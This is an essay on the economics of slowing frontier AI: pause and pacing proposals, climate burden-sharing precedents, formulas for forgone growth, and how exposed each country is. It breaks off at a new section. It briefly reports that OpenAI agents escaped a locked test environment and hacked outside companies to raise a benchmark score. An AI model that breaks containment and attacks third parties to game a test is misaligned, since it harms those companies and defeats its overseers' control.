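# Who should bear the economic costs of slowing frontier AI development

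## Proposals to slow AI and how climate talks divide costs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. Since 2023 researchers and campaigners have proposed slowing that work, and in 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies joined them. They fear that models will grow more capable faster than anyone learns to control them. If better AI would bring growth, profits and new medicines, a slowdown would delay them, and some countries and people would lose more than others. Deciding who should bear that loss is a problem of burden-sharing, which means dividing the cost of an effort among the parties it protects. Governments have argued over burden-sharing in the United Nations climate talks for more than thirty years, so those talks are the obvious place to look for precedents.

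### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still thinks the letter came too early. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of 2023 could barely act in the world, so researchers would have had little to study in the time they gained. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

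In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, published a draft treaty proposing a halt with no fixed end. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power, or compute, that anyone may use to train a model, track AI chips to check compliance, and ban research leading towards AI far beyond human ability until people could build it safely.

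AI companies mostly stayed out of the debate over slowing AI until the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On June 4, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

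That month 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Because each company and country faces strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would make a slowdown possible, though they didn't ask for a slowdown itself.

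Amodei went further in September. Two things had changed his mind: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a more capable swarm of agents might do. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that someone independent can check its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
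2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help, since some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all.

Amodei wrote in his first essay that pacing, his word for a slowdown, does not mean halting. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed that essay. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a US law that would include speed limits on self-improving AI. Campaigners outside the industry want a worldwide stop to frontier AI, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

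### Four kinds of slowdown

"Slowing AI" can refer to measures that differ greatly in what they stop, and so in who bears the costs. Comparing them is easier with a baseline, which is what would happen without any slowdown. Forgone growth is the output that a slowdown prevents or delays relative to this baseline.

**A waiting period** is the mildest proposal. After finishing a model, the developer must wait a set time before using it to improve later models. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend the wait. Anthropic itself adopted 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors. The rule covers only research, so the company could still sell the new model during the wait. The cost falls first on the developer's research and later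 on customers, who wait longer for the next model.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a 60-to-90-day wait applied to every model improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, built by a group that expects fast progress. They still help in estimating the economic cost, because a measure that delays AI's whole economic effect by four weeks can't cost anyone years of growth.

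Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also postponed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" for a race in which the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the model behind that estimate is a little too low here. Both may be right, because a firm's sacrifice and the time the world gains are separate quantities. A scheme that counted only the sacrifice would reward some expensive delays that gain little time.

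**A cap on compute** limits the computing power that developers may use. The draft treaty would cap the size of any training run. Lifland favours capping the compute that companies use for AI research, an idea Amodei is less enthusiastic about. Who pays depends on the type of cap. Chips that a company may no longer use for research can serve customers instead, so a research cap might make existing AI cheaper for a while. A strict cap on all training would cut demand for new chips and data centres, which would affect many people's savings. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, and that about a third of American wealth is in those shares.

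**A speed limit on AI that improves AI** would aim to stop what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, and that one builds the next, with no human intervening or understanding the result. He favours enforcing the limit with a waiting period. The process has already partly begun. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, The Straits Times reported. The cost of a speed limit would be the lost gains from an acceleration that mostly hasn't happened yet, and nobody can identify the people who would have been cured or become richer sooner.

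**A pause**, the strictest slowdown, stops frontier development for a set time or until some condition is met. Existing models could stay in use, so current customers would keep what they have. Investors who paid for future models and the staff who build them would lose most directly. Everyone else would lose any benefits the next models would have brought.

Advocates of a pause argue that milder measures achieve too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström has likened frontier development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he judged that a 14-day wait would slow the car from 90 km/h to about 85. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so he would pause AI research soon and use the time to negotiate. Amodei replies that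 authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to doubt the last point. The two sides disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is, which affects how much cost there is to divide. Lifland's view implies years of forgone growth, while Amodei's implies perhaps one or two.

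### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay. Stanciuc (2026) reported his position as "Whoever wins with AI wins" in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Trump sees AI as a contest with China, and Congress was too divided to act without him, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that a company that believes its technology is unsafe can stop without being forced to, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026). At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) described as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

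Kratsios is right that no law obliges Anthropic to race. But his answer amounts to making whoever worries most pay the whole cost. A company that stops alone gives up its revenue and its lead while its rivals carry on, so the world gains little safety. The rivals also benefit from that safety without paying for it, which economists call free riding. Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if everyone slowed down, yet each does better by racing whatever the others do.

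Governments can also force a slowdown, and a case from June 2026 suggests who then bears the costs. Muhammad Amir of Deakin University writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its most capable models, and that the company could comply only by switching them off for everyone. Customers everywhere lost access because of a US decision.

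The dilemma is worse between countries. Amir thinks Washington would not accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was honouring it, and that Beijing would not stop while American firms held the lead. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), Amodei opposes a pause by the United States alone. He says a global pause is worth trying, but puts the chance of China joining at "very low". He considers it more realistic for democracies to slow their own companies and hold China back with export controls, while the Chinese Communist Party restrains AI at home because AI threatens its power.

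Governments could agree to measures short of a pause. Amodei ranks these by difficulty in the September essay, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves would be harder still.

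Diplomacy has not gone as far as any of these proposals. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at a November summit in Shenzhen, Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules. The two governments have not agreed to a slowdown, and neither has proposed how to divide the cost of one.

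### How the climate treaties divide the burden

Climate negotiators have had to produce such plans, and have tried three approaches.

Climate talks divide costs using a principle from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments adopted in 1992. All states share a duty to protect the climate, but they owe different amounts, according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". The phrase combines two reasons for asking more of rich countries: they caused most of the problem, and they can best afford to fix it. In 1992 both reasons applied to much the same countries, so governments didn't have to choose between them. The convention listed those countries in an annex and said that they should take the lead. The annex hardly changed afterwards, while China, which was not on it, became the world's largest emitter.

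The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied the principle by setting binding targets for industrialised countries, which together came to a cut of about 5% below 1990 emissions, averaged over 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no binding targets. A rich country could also pay for a project that cut emissions in a poor one and count the saving towards its own target, so the country that paid for a cut did not have to be the one where it happened. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, after its Senate objected to a deal that left developing countries unbound. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* also attributes the American absence to the method of negotiation, arguing that strict targets negotiated by all the parties together probably scare some of them away.

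Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, which over 190 parties have joined, each country writes its own pledge and submits a new one every five years that should be more ambitious than the last. The agreement does not legally oblige countries to meet their pledges. It still treats developed and developing countries differently, mostly over money, since developed countries must help developing ones pay for cutting emissions and adapting to a hotter climate. Developed countries had promised $100 billion a year by 2020, reached that amount two years late, and agreed in 2024 to aim for at least $300 billion a year by 2035.

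The Paris Agreement secured wide participation by imposing only weak obligations. Scholars cited in Harvard International Review complain that states can pledge little and free-ride, and that governments hesitate to criticise each other because their own records are poor. The Kyoto Protocol's obligations were stronger, but they did not bind the largest emitter at the time.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

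The United Nations has compared AI to climate change, arguing that in both cases the costs fall unevenly and poorer countries need help. Three differences between them matter a lot for dividing the cost.

Every country emits greenhouse gases, but a few firms in the United States and China do most frontier AI work. A deal to slow AI should therefore be easier to reach, since it could begin with two governments and perhaps a dozen companies. A Kyoto-style rule that binds only the leaders would not favour the others, which have no frontier work to cut. But the two governments are rivals in AI, and Harvard International Review suggests that they may have less will to restrain themselves on AI than on climate. The group may also grow, because Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and these are closing the gap with the leading models.

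Warming depends on how much carbon dioxide has built up in the air. A tonne does about the same damage whoever emits it, so an agreement that achieves half the cuts brings roughly half the benefit, and negotiators can argue over shares of the remaining budget. The worst AI risks depend on whether anyone builds a system with a dangerous capability. If one country refuses to slow down and builds one, everyone else's restraint may only have delayed the danger, and negotiators have no budget of safe training runs to divide. Avoiding a tonne of carbon is also a benefit in itself, while a year without new models helps only if researchers use it to make the next ones safer, which is why Amodei kept asking what the extra time was for. The contrast isn't perfect, because the climate has tipping points and some AI harms, such as cyberattacks, grow gradually as models improve.

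Poor countries have long claimed room to develop with fossil fuels, as today's rich countries did, and some already fear that limits on AI development in poorer countries would stop them catching up, according to Harvard International Review. The last difference is in how restraint by rich countries affects poor ones. When Germany burns less coal, a farmer in Bangladesh mostly gains, through a cooler climate. When a company in San Francisco trains its next model a year later, the same farmer gets some protection but may also wait a year longer for a better crop adviser or a new drug. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is even partly right, poor countries exempted from a slowdown, as Kyoto exempted them from targets, would still bear much of its cost because these benefits would reach them later.

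## What counts as a cost of slowing down

People have to agree on what the cost of a slowdown is before they can divide it. Measured in output, the cost is the gap between what the economy would have produced without the slowdown and what it produces with it, added up over every year until the two paths meet again, if they ever do. Once a slowdown begins, the path without it can only be estimated with models, so any figure for the cost depends on assumptions about how much AI would have contributed to the economy.

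### Late output and missing output

If slowing AI means that a drug it would have helped to discover in 2029 arrives in 2030 instead, the world permanently loses a year of the drug's use. For the whole economy, the size of the loss depends on whether AI raises output by a fixed amount or keeps adding to growth. If AI raises output by 10% in total and then adds nothing further, a one-year delay costs about 10% of one year's output, spread over the years before the slowed economy catches up with the baseline. If AI keeps adding to growth indefinitely, the slowed economy eventually grows as fast as the baseline, but its output stays lower.

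A laboratory that pauses development need not progress more slowly afterwards. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that stops developing for a year while its stock of chips keeps growing. In the scenario, its compute quadruples during the pause, so it can follow its original research path a year late using an eighth of its compute instead of half. The rest is free for customers or safety work. This assumes that chipmakers keep building at the old pace during the pause, which is doubtful if the pause also reduces demand for chips.

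Most of the economy doesn't work at the frontier, and existing models can keep spreading while new ones are delayed. The forum post *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* (Guthmann, 2026) lists what could continue if frontier training stopped: adapting existing models to particular jobs, improving the software around them, reorganising companies to use them, and running data centres more efficiently. Guthmann asked how much growth such a world would lose and said he hadn't seen a great analysis. Another post, *financial costs of an ai pause*, treats the share of AI's near-term value that needs new training runs as unknown and tries 25%, 50% and 80%.

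That share matters because adoption is often the slow part. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes AI's effect on production through several quantities, including the range of tasks AI can affect, how widely firms use it for those tasks, and the gain from each use. A slowdown mainly affects the range of tasks and the gain from each use. If hospitals need five years to adopt what AI can already do, a four-month delay in the next model may cost them very little.

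Data-centre construction has made up a large share of recent American growth, but counting that whole share as a cost of slowing down would overstate the cost. A columnist at the newsletter Slow Boring objects to this kind of estimate because it changes one thing while holding the rest of the economy fixed. Electricians, generators and capital that leave data centres can go elsewhere, though some would sit idle for a while first.

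### A rough formula

Let *g* be the economy's yearly growth without AI and *a* the percentage points that AI adds. The baseline then grows at *g + a*. Suppose a slowdown holds back AI's contribution for *D* years, so that the economy grows at *g* during that time and at *g + a* again afterwards. From then on its output is e^(−aD) times the baseline. For small delays the shortfall, 1 − e^(−aD), is very close to *a* times *D*, which gives a rule simple enough for the back of an envelope:

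**yearly cost ≈ a × D × yearly output**

World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year. The table applies the rule to a mild case and a severe one.

| | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Growth that AI adds (*a*) | 0.5 points a year | 5 points a year |
| Delay (*D*) | 4 months | 1 year |
| Shortfall in yearly output | 0.17% | 5% |
| Shortfall in dollars | $200 billion a year | $6 trillion a year |
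| Per person in the world | about $25 a year | about $730 a year |

The cost in the severe case is thirty times the cost in the mild case. The length of the delay accounts for a factor of three, and the growth that AI adds accounts for a factor of ten. Governments can choose roughly how long the delay lasts, but they can only guess how much growth AI would add.

If only half of AI's contribution depends on new frontier models, both costs halve. The $200 billion shortfall recurs every year until the slowed path catches up. The rule also assumes a steady *a*. If AI's contribution is accelerating, a delay costs little at first but much more later, when it postpones the largest gains.

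*D* can also be longer or shorter than the restriction itself. By Lifland's estimates, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of white-collar work by longer than the wait, and the mild case's four months falls within his range. He calls his assumption generous because it applies the wait to every small improvement in a model. A rule that covered only major new models would cause a shorter delay. Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days at most, so multiplying *a* by the six weeks would overstate the world's loss at least fourteenfold.

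### How much growth AI adds

The broadest evidence on *a* comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public about AI's effect on the US economy. The median respondent in each group expected the economy to grow 2.5% a year, while government agencies and private forecasters usually forecast about 2.0% over the medium run. The difference suggests that *a* is about half a percentage point. This estimate is rough because the agencies may already have included some effect from AI, and some economists in the survey lowered their growth forecasts because of ageing populations and trade wars.

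*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same study, reports that the economists put a 14% chance on rapid progress by 2030, with AI that could run a business as well as a highly competent chief executive. Even in that case, the median economist expected growth of 3.5%. The paper's abstract gives around 4% for experts, so *a* would be between 1.5 and 2 points. The uncertainty is large, with the economists' 80% range for growth in 2050, given rapid progress, running from 1% to 7%.

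Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how fast AI would improve. Many economists doubted that new capabilities would turn quickly into output, because power stations take years to build and firms take time to reorganise. If they are right, slowing the frontier would cost little, because these delays limit growth more than AI capabilities do. But the experts answered between October 2025 and February 2026, before the events that led the heads of the AI companies to ask for a slowdown.

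Korinek and colleagues built three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In 2030, US output would be 1.6% above its path without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% above in the substantial one and 32% above in the extreme one. Averaged over four years, that is about 0.4, 2 and 7 percentage points of extra growth a year, but almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. By 2030, the economy in the extreme scenario grows at 15% a year, with AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work. When the team put the median answers of 10,980 American adults into the model, the result was near the substantial scenario.

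These scenarios also set an upper limit on the cost. In a given year, a slowdown cannot cost more than AI would have added by then, so if the modest scenario is right, even a complete halt could not cost the United States more than 1.6% of its output in 2030. The actual cost would be lower because existing models would still produce some of that gain.

Published estimates of the extra growth from AI range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The article compares the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years with a Korinek scenario in which growth reaches 18% a year. It calls the difference 25-fold, but converting Acemoglu's ten-year total to a yearly rate makes it more than 200-fold.

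The article traces the spread to three disagreements:

- **Which tasks AI can do.** Acemoglu thinks work such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class will resist automation, because nobody can easily check whether it was done well. Korinek sees a continuous scale of difficulty that AI keeps climbing.
- **How fast institutions adapt.** Economists at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, expect rules, licences and liability to hold adoption back. Those at Goldman Sachs expect capital to clear such obstacles wherever there is money to be made.
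- **Whether AI can automate research.** If it can, the number of researchers grows with compute instead of population, and growth could keep accelerating. Otherwise AI makes the world richer once, and growth returns to its old rate.

The last disagreement matters most to the cost of a speed limit on AI that improves AI, because the limit would slow the process the optimists count on. Korinek and colleagues find that faster innovation adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 in all three scenarios, but they warn that their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

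Almost all of these estimates are for the United States or other rich economies. The world figure is probably lower because poorer countries tend to adopt new technology later, so the severe case makes a strong assumption in applying five points to the whole world.

The variables *a* and *D* also don't vary independently. Lifland's group expects AI to automate nearly all white-collar work within a few years, and anyone who believes that should expect AI to add a great deal to growth. If the world economy grew 15% a year, as in the extreme scenario, instead of a normal 2%, the same four-month delay would cost more than 4% of output, or about $5 trillion a year, compared with $200 billion in the mild case. People who expect the most from AI, many of whom also think it might kill everyone, should therefore expect even a mild slowdown to be expensive.

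### Should the baseline include the danger?

All the figures so far compare a slowed path with a baseline in which nothing goes wrong. Korinek and colleagues list catastrophic risk among the forces their model omits. But advocates want a slowdown because they think the baseline carries a risk of disaster, so leaving that risk out of the calculation assumes they are wrong.

Let *p* be the chance that AI permanently ends the economy on the baseline, and suppose a slowdown lowers that chance by *q* but otherwise reduces output by a fraction aD. As a share of what baseline output would be if all went well, expected output is 1 − p on the baseline and (1 − p + q) × (1 − aD) on the slowed path. The slowed path has higher expected output when *q* is greater than about aD × (1 − p). If *p* is 10%, the slowdown has to cut the risk by about 0.15 percentage points in the mild case, and 4.5 points in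 the severe case, to make up for the lost output. This calculation counts only output and leaves out the value of the lives.

The economist Charles Jones, who also co-wrote the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, does the fuller calculation in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and asks how long people should keep using it. They should continue as long as growth divided by risk, here 10, exceeds the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. In the United States that value is about 6, since regulators' figures imply roughly $250,000 for a year of life and the average person consumes about $40,000. The value rises as people get richer and have more to live for, so at some point they should stop.

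In Jones's model, the best time to stop AI growth depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. The best choice is then 40 years of AI growth, which would make people 55 times richer and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, there is a limit to how much wellbeing consumption can provide, and the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% total risk of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the ratio of annual growth to annual risk falls to 5, below the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, and the best choice is never to start. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", but the main finding is how much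 the best choice changes with the assumptions.

In his second model, everyone faces a single risk when AI arrives instead of a yearly one, and he calculates the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | 10% growth, and death rates halve | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people who already live well gain little from it. Longer life justifies a much larger risk, since extra years of life and the danger of extinction are measured in the same unit. Much of the cost of a slowdown is therefore delayed medical progress, which GDP measures badly. Jones adds that poorer people would accept bigger gambles because extra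 consumption is worth more to them. A single world total for the cost does not show that difference.

The 2023 models mostly compare using AI with not using it, whereas a slowdown is a choice about timing. Jones noted that waiting might be best while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden (2024), in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, extended the model to pauses, and in 2025 reported a coding error in his table of results. With the corrected code, some pause is worthwhile in certain settings where the original table showed none.

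In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates how much GDP it is worth giving up to reduce that risk. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a death risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones assumes that spending can eliminate at most half of the risk from AI, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Even so, his central estimate is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. Across a wide range of assumptions, with no value placed on future generations, the average is above 8%, and spending at least 1% is worthwhile in most cases.

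The mild case's 0.17% looks low next to those figures, and the severe case's 5% is below the average but well above the minimum. The comparison holds only if a slowdown reduces risk about as effectively as the spending Jones considers, and that depends on what researchers do with the extra time.

### What the time would buy

The conclusions of the 2026 papers on the best pace for AI depend mostly on how fast waiting makes AI safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that AI far beyond human ability could hold their death rates at those of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. Developing such AI would then not lower their life expectancy even if it carried a 97% chance of immediate death. If the AI added only 20 years, the highest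 risk that would not lower life expectancy would be about 33%.

In Bostrom's model, when waiting makes AI safer, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and there should be none at all if the initial risk is low. The best delay is longest when safety research advances rather slowly. If research advances quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it makes almost no progress, waiting achieves almost nothing while people go on dying of other causes. Bostrom would rather reach the capability fast and pause briefly before full use. Much of this result depends on leaving out future generations. His earlier research found that very long delays can be best once future people count.

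Gan's paper comes closest to estimating the cost of a particular slowdown. It takes its numbers from the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if the last stage of development runs at full speed for 18 months. Other forecasts are much lower, with medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that spends a year on safety research before resuming its old path, and puts all its spare compute into safety from then on, cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%. Its customers lose 13% of the value of its services over five years, and everything in the first two. If safety research is more productive, seven and a half months of it keep the danger under the same monthly limit, and customers lose 4.1% over five years. These losses are shares of what AI services are worth to their users, which is far less than world output.

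Timing matters almost as much as length in this model. A month's pause lowers the total danger most at the start, because the knowledge gained makes every later model safer. By about the sixteenth month of the eighteen, a pause would increase the danger, because the models already in use are dangerous by then and new knowledge can reduce little of the remaining risk. Gan is most uncertain about how productive safety research is. If its productivity is below 57% of his central estimate, no rule can keep the monthly risk under his limit without delaying development by more than a year. Nobody has yet collected the evidence a government would need to promise both low risk and low cost.

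A regulator also learns during the wait. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning about a technology by using it more widely, which may do irreversible harm, from learning by letting time pass, which delays the gains. The regulator in their model doesn't know what the company knows or how much the company cares about harm to others. They prove that a cap on speed that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in gives the best worst-case guarantee. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. They don't estimate its economic cost, but a cap that loosens on good news should sacrifice less growth than a fixed one.

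### Is the baseline safe, or even a gain?

Slowing AI development also carries risks. Bostrom argues that a world without advanced AI has dangers of its own, including weapons and technologies that AI might help to control. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that once any risky technology exists, faster development can bring remedies sooner, and richer societies will spend more on safety. They conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a positive, and possibly high, rate of technological growth. This is a stronger argument against stopping all technological development permanently than against slowing one dangerous technology while the rest continue.

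Two other papers give reasons to doubt that the baseline is a gain. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in a large enough market, firms race to build AI as capable as people even when success has negative expected value for them, because each fears that a rival will get there first. A slowdown could then leave these firms better off, and their forgone revenue would overstate their loss. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a household that expects AI to displace it and cannot buy the founders' stakes and unlisted shares that would profit. That household can rationally pay to halt AI even if AI makes the economy as a whole richer. If it could buy those shares, it would be insured and have less reason to halt AI.

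AI's risks may also arrive before its large economic gains. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth depends on its weakest links, the steps that people must still do themselves, so large gains will come only when AI can do nearly all of those steps. But an attacker needs to break only one link. If he is right, a slowdown in the next few years would give up modest growth while the danger is already rising.

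### Gains that nobody was entitled to

All these calculations count forgone growth as a loss, and some people would object to that. When a court stops a factory from dumping solvent in a river, the town doesn't owe the owner his lost profit, because he never had a right to profit from endangering his neighbours. If training a more capable model exposes eight billion people to a risk of death that they haven't accepted, the growth it would bring looks much like the factory owner's profit. The proper baseline would then be what developers would do if they respected everyone else's safety, and a slowdown that only brought them back to it would take nothing from them. The objection can apply even if disaster is unlikely, as long as the risk is too high to impose on people without asking.

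Most of the people who lose out when frontier AI slows are patients, customers and workers, who train no models and endanger nobody. A woman whose cancer drug arrives two years late has lost something, whatever one thinks of the company that would have found it. Societies also let people impose small risks on strangers, by driving or by flying aircraft over houses, because nearly everyone gains from the permission. Whether frontier AI deserves the same permission depends on how large the risk is and who shares the gains, so pointing out that AI development endangers others is no substitute for estimating the risk.

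The reply is right about how to measure losses, but the objection is right that a real loss does not always entitle anyone to compensation. An account of the costs should therefore keep the ordinary baseline, count the avoided danger as a benefit alongside the forgone growth, and treat each group's entitlement to compensation as a separate question. A cancer patient and an AI company's shareholder may both lose from the same slowdown, but the shareholder has a much weaker claim.

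## Which countries would lose growth

A slowdown can reduce a country's growth in four ways. Companies may build fewer data centres there, or buy fewer of the chips and machines it exports. Its AI companies may earn less, which leaves the government less to tax. Workers wait longer for better tools. And the country may fall behind a rival. The United States is exposed in all four ways, Taiwan mostly through its exports, and Malawi almost entirely through the wait for better tools.

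### Where AI is built and used

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. The gap is wider when compute is counted by owner. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That count leaves out chips smuggled past American export controls, which may make up about a third of China's compute. Africa and Latin America together have 3% of the world's AI compute, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026).

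Private investment is even more lopsided. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, gives 2025 totals of $285.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China. These figures leave out government money, which matters more in China.

Use of AI is spread more evenly, though very few people in the poorest countries use it. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, against 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income ones and 0.7% in low-income ones, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). ChatGPT use is a poor measure of AI use in China, where most people use other models. A Microsoft report cited by Brookings covers AI tools in general and finds a smaller gap, with 24.7% of working-age people using them in the richer "Global North"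 and 14.1% in the poorer "Global South" in late 2025.

### The United States

The United States would lose the most money of any country, though less than its spending on data centres suggests. GDP counts what a country produces, so when Microsoft buys a chip made in Taiwan, the manufacturing adds to Taiwan's GDP. American purchases of advanced AI products have tripled since 2023, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. That helps to explain why the International Monetary Fund thought the pickup in technology investment had added only about 0.3 percentage points to American growth in the first three quarters of 2025, as reported in Prothom Alo's *IMF lifts 2026 global growth forecast but flags AI, trade risks*. Spending has grown a lot since then, so the figure is probably higher now.

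American companies would lose the most profit, because they earn most of it. China's six leading AI firms bring in about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The US government would share in any loss, since it taxes corporate profits at 21% and taxes shareholders' capital gains.

American firms also use AI more intensively than most. According to one study the World Bank cites, AI had raised labour productivity by 2026 to 2.2% above the level forecast in January 2020. A slowdown would delay further gains without reversing this one.

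If the United States slowed frontier AI development alone, it would lose money and part of its lead over China. If China slowed by the same amount, the lead would stay roughly the same, and the United States would lose only money.

### China

China has less AI revenue to lose, but it makes hardware for other countries' data centres. The World Bank ranks it first among developing countries in exports of "AI-enabling" goods, such as chips, electronics and data-centre equipment. If American companies stopped expanding, some Chinese factories would lose orders, even if Beijing had not agreed to any slowdown.

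The effect on China's position in the race is harder to judge. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. One of Huawei's flagship data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. By these figures, China is falling further behind in compute, so a joint slowdown would stop the gap from widening.

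Chinese leaders may dislike a halt to all frontier research, because it would bind both countries and keep China permanently in second place. A cap on the size of training runs, set higher than Chinese companies can reach, would bind only American companies. Tighter chip controls, which Amodei considers more realistic than a deal with Beijing, would impose the cost on China without its consent. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in the supply of chips.

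### The chip suppliers

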